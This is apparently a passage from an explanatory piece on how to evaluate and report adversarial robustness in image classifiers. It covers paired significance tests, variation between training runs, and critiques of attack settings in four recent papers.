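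Every row of the results table uses the same images, so the drop between rows is more certain than the margins of error imply. In the invented example, runs 2 to 10 broke 12 more of the 1,000 images, although the drop might be somewhat different on other images. Overlapping margins of error for one run and ten runs do not mean that the extra runs had no effect.

The margin does not include error from a weak attack, so a result of 52.9% ± 3.1 points does not mean that the true robust accuracy is probably above 49.8%.

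### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose model A correctly classifies 529 of 1,000 attacked images and model B 509. If each model were tested on its own random sample, the margin of error for the two-point difference would be ±4.4 points, too large to tell which model is better. But evaluators nearly always test both models on the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both. A paired test accounts for this shared difficulty.

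Images on which both models succeed or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, b and c should be similar, and

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The same two accuracies can lead to different conclusions:

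| | Models that fail on similar images | Models that fail on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 489 | 369 |
| Only A right | 40 | 160 |
| Only B right | 20 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 451 | 331 |
| Difference in accuracy | 2.0 ± 1.5 points | 2.0 ± 3.4 points |
| z | 2.58 | 1.15 |

A's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of images in the first case, but it could easily be in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies, so the evaluator should report b and c, or list the images on which each model failed.

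*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) reuses adversarial examples from earlier training epochs. Adding this method to TRADES raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.84% to 49.79%, or 95 more correct out of 10,000 images. This difference would not be significant if the samples were independent (z = 1.34). In a paired test, it would be significant if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 2,350 images, which is plausible because they share an architecture and most of their training method.

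Even then, the test would compare only two trained networks. Training the same method again with another seed gives a different network, so a claim about methods needs several training runs of each. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. If two equally good methods both varied this much, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and a lead of 0.95 points would not be unusual.

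If all five networks are tested on the same images, the ±0.76 spread between them reflects differences in training and in the attack's random draws, but not the sampling error from the choice of images. An evaluation should report both sources of error and label them separately.

### What recent papers report

Two more papers show how practice varies. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested whether defences against the reconstruction of training images make classifiers easier to fool. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a training method that limits a network's reliance on misleading backgrounds. All four papers use AutoAttack, and three also use ordinary PGD. The table lists the attack settings given in each paper's description of its evaluation.

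| | Mahdi and colleagues | Torp and colleagues | Habibi and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack version | Standard | Standard | Randomised, 20 draws per step | Standard |
| PGD steps | 40 | No separate PGD test | 10, 20, 50 and 100 | 10, 20 and 50 |
| PGD step size | 0.01 | | Not given | Not given |
| PGD runs | 5 | | 5 | Not given |

Four papers are too few to describe the whole field, but their omissions and choices affect how readers should interpret the results.

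Mahdi and colleagues give the most complete PGD settings. On a network trained with their method for 50 epochs, they report accuracy after 1, 5, 10 and 20 runs: 52.23%, 51.94%, 51.86% and 51.82%. They call these runs "restarts", but the figure for one restart matches their result for a single 40-step attack, so their count includes the first run. They take the small drops as a sign that the attack is near full strength and the gradients are sound. But on their main network, five runs of PGD with cross-entropy left 52.97% accuracy, while PGD with the margin loss left 50.89% and AutoAttack left 49.79%. Extra restarts barely lowered accuracy because of the loss, even though many errors remained to be found.

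The choice of attack also changes the order of Mahdi and colleagues' baselines. MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, beats TRADES by 52.71% to 51.72% under five-run PGD, but loses to it by 47.22% to 48.84% under AutoAttack. The most important omission from their report is a measure of variation between training runs. They also chose the training epoch with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on the test set. This tends to inflate the reported figure, because the chosen epoch may have done well on those images partly by chance. Using a separate validation set would avoid the problem.

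Luo and colleagues use 10-step PGD to measure the robust generalisation gap, which is accuracy under attack on the training images minus accuracy under attack on the test images. On CIFAR-10, they report a gap of 2.86 points for their method and 3.51 for its predecessor. They chose this attack because it is standard and computationally stable, but it has the same number of steps as the training attack, and AutoAttack lowers test accuracy by another 7.3 points. Both accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so their difference could be too high or too low. If AutoAttack lowered accuracy on the training images by only another 5 points, for example, the gap would be about 5.2 points instead of 2.86. Running AutoAttack on a random sample of training images would give an estimate of the gap under the stronger attack.

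Two other details in the same paper are hard to interpret. The background section defines the Carlini–Wagner attack as a search for the smallest L2 perturbation, but the results section applies an attack of that name under an L∞ budget. One ImageNet table gives a budget of 8/255, although the main ImageNet results use 4/255. A single settings table would have shown whether the larger budget was intended.

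Torp and colleagues cite the 2019 checklist and report the result of each AutoAttack component as well as the joint result. NegLS was one of the defences they tested on a set of face photographs. At ε = 0.031, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one NegLS network with 78.2% accuracy, while targeted DLR left it with none. The joint accuracy of zero is correct, but other researchers need the separate results to see that cross-entropy attacks fail on this kind of network.

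They also state that they attacked 1,024 validation images, which gives a margin of error of up to ±3.1 points. But some accuracies under attack are higher than the clean accuracy beside them. For example, an undefended ResNet-18 has 95.0% clean accuracy and 95.9% under attack at ε = 0.00001. An attack can't raise joint accuracy on the same images, so the clean figure almost certainly comes from a different set. Clean accuracy on the 1,024 attacked images would show how much of each drop was due to the attack.

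Habibi and colleagues' network passes an image through layers of simulated oscillators with random starting states. They trained it without adversarial examples and report 76.63% as its main robust accuracy. Yet PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to their network reduced its accuracy to 70.59%. A white-box attack should normally be at least as strong as a transferred one, so this is a warning sign that theirs was too weak. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further, but the main figure should still have been no higher than 70.59%. It might be lower again if an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under both attacks.

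The step size they left out also matters. Accuracy under PGD fell from 77.90% with 20 steps to 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100, so the attack was still finding errors when it stopped. They interpret the steady fall as a sign of informative gradients, but it also means the attack fails the checklist's doubling test. Without the step size, readers can't tell whether the steps were too small or the network needed a longer attack.

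Carlini and colleagues ask authors to compare new defences with the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has reached against earlier ones, because the original figure is wrong once someone has broken the defence. Habibi and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% for DiffPure, although Kassis and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to 39.45%. Reporting 39.45% instead would widen the new method's apparent lead, but readers would also see that an earlier randomised defence had scored above 70% before someone attacked it properly.
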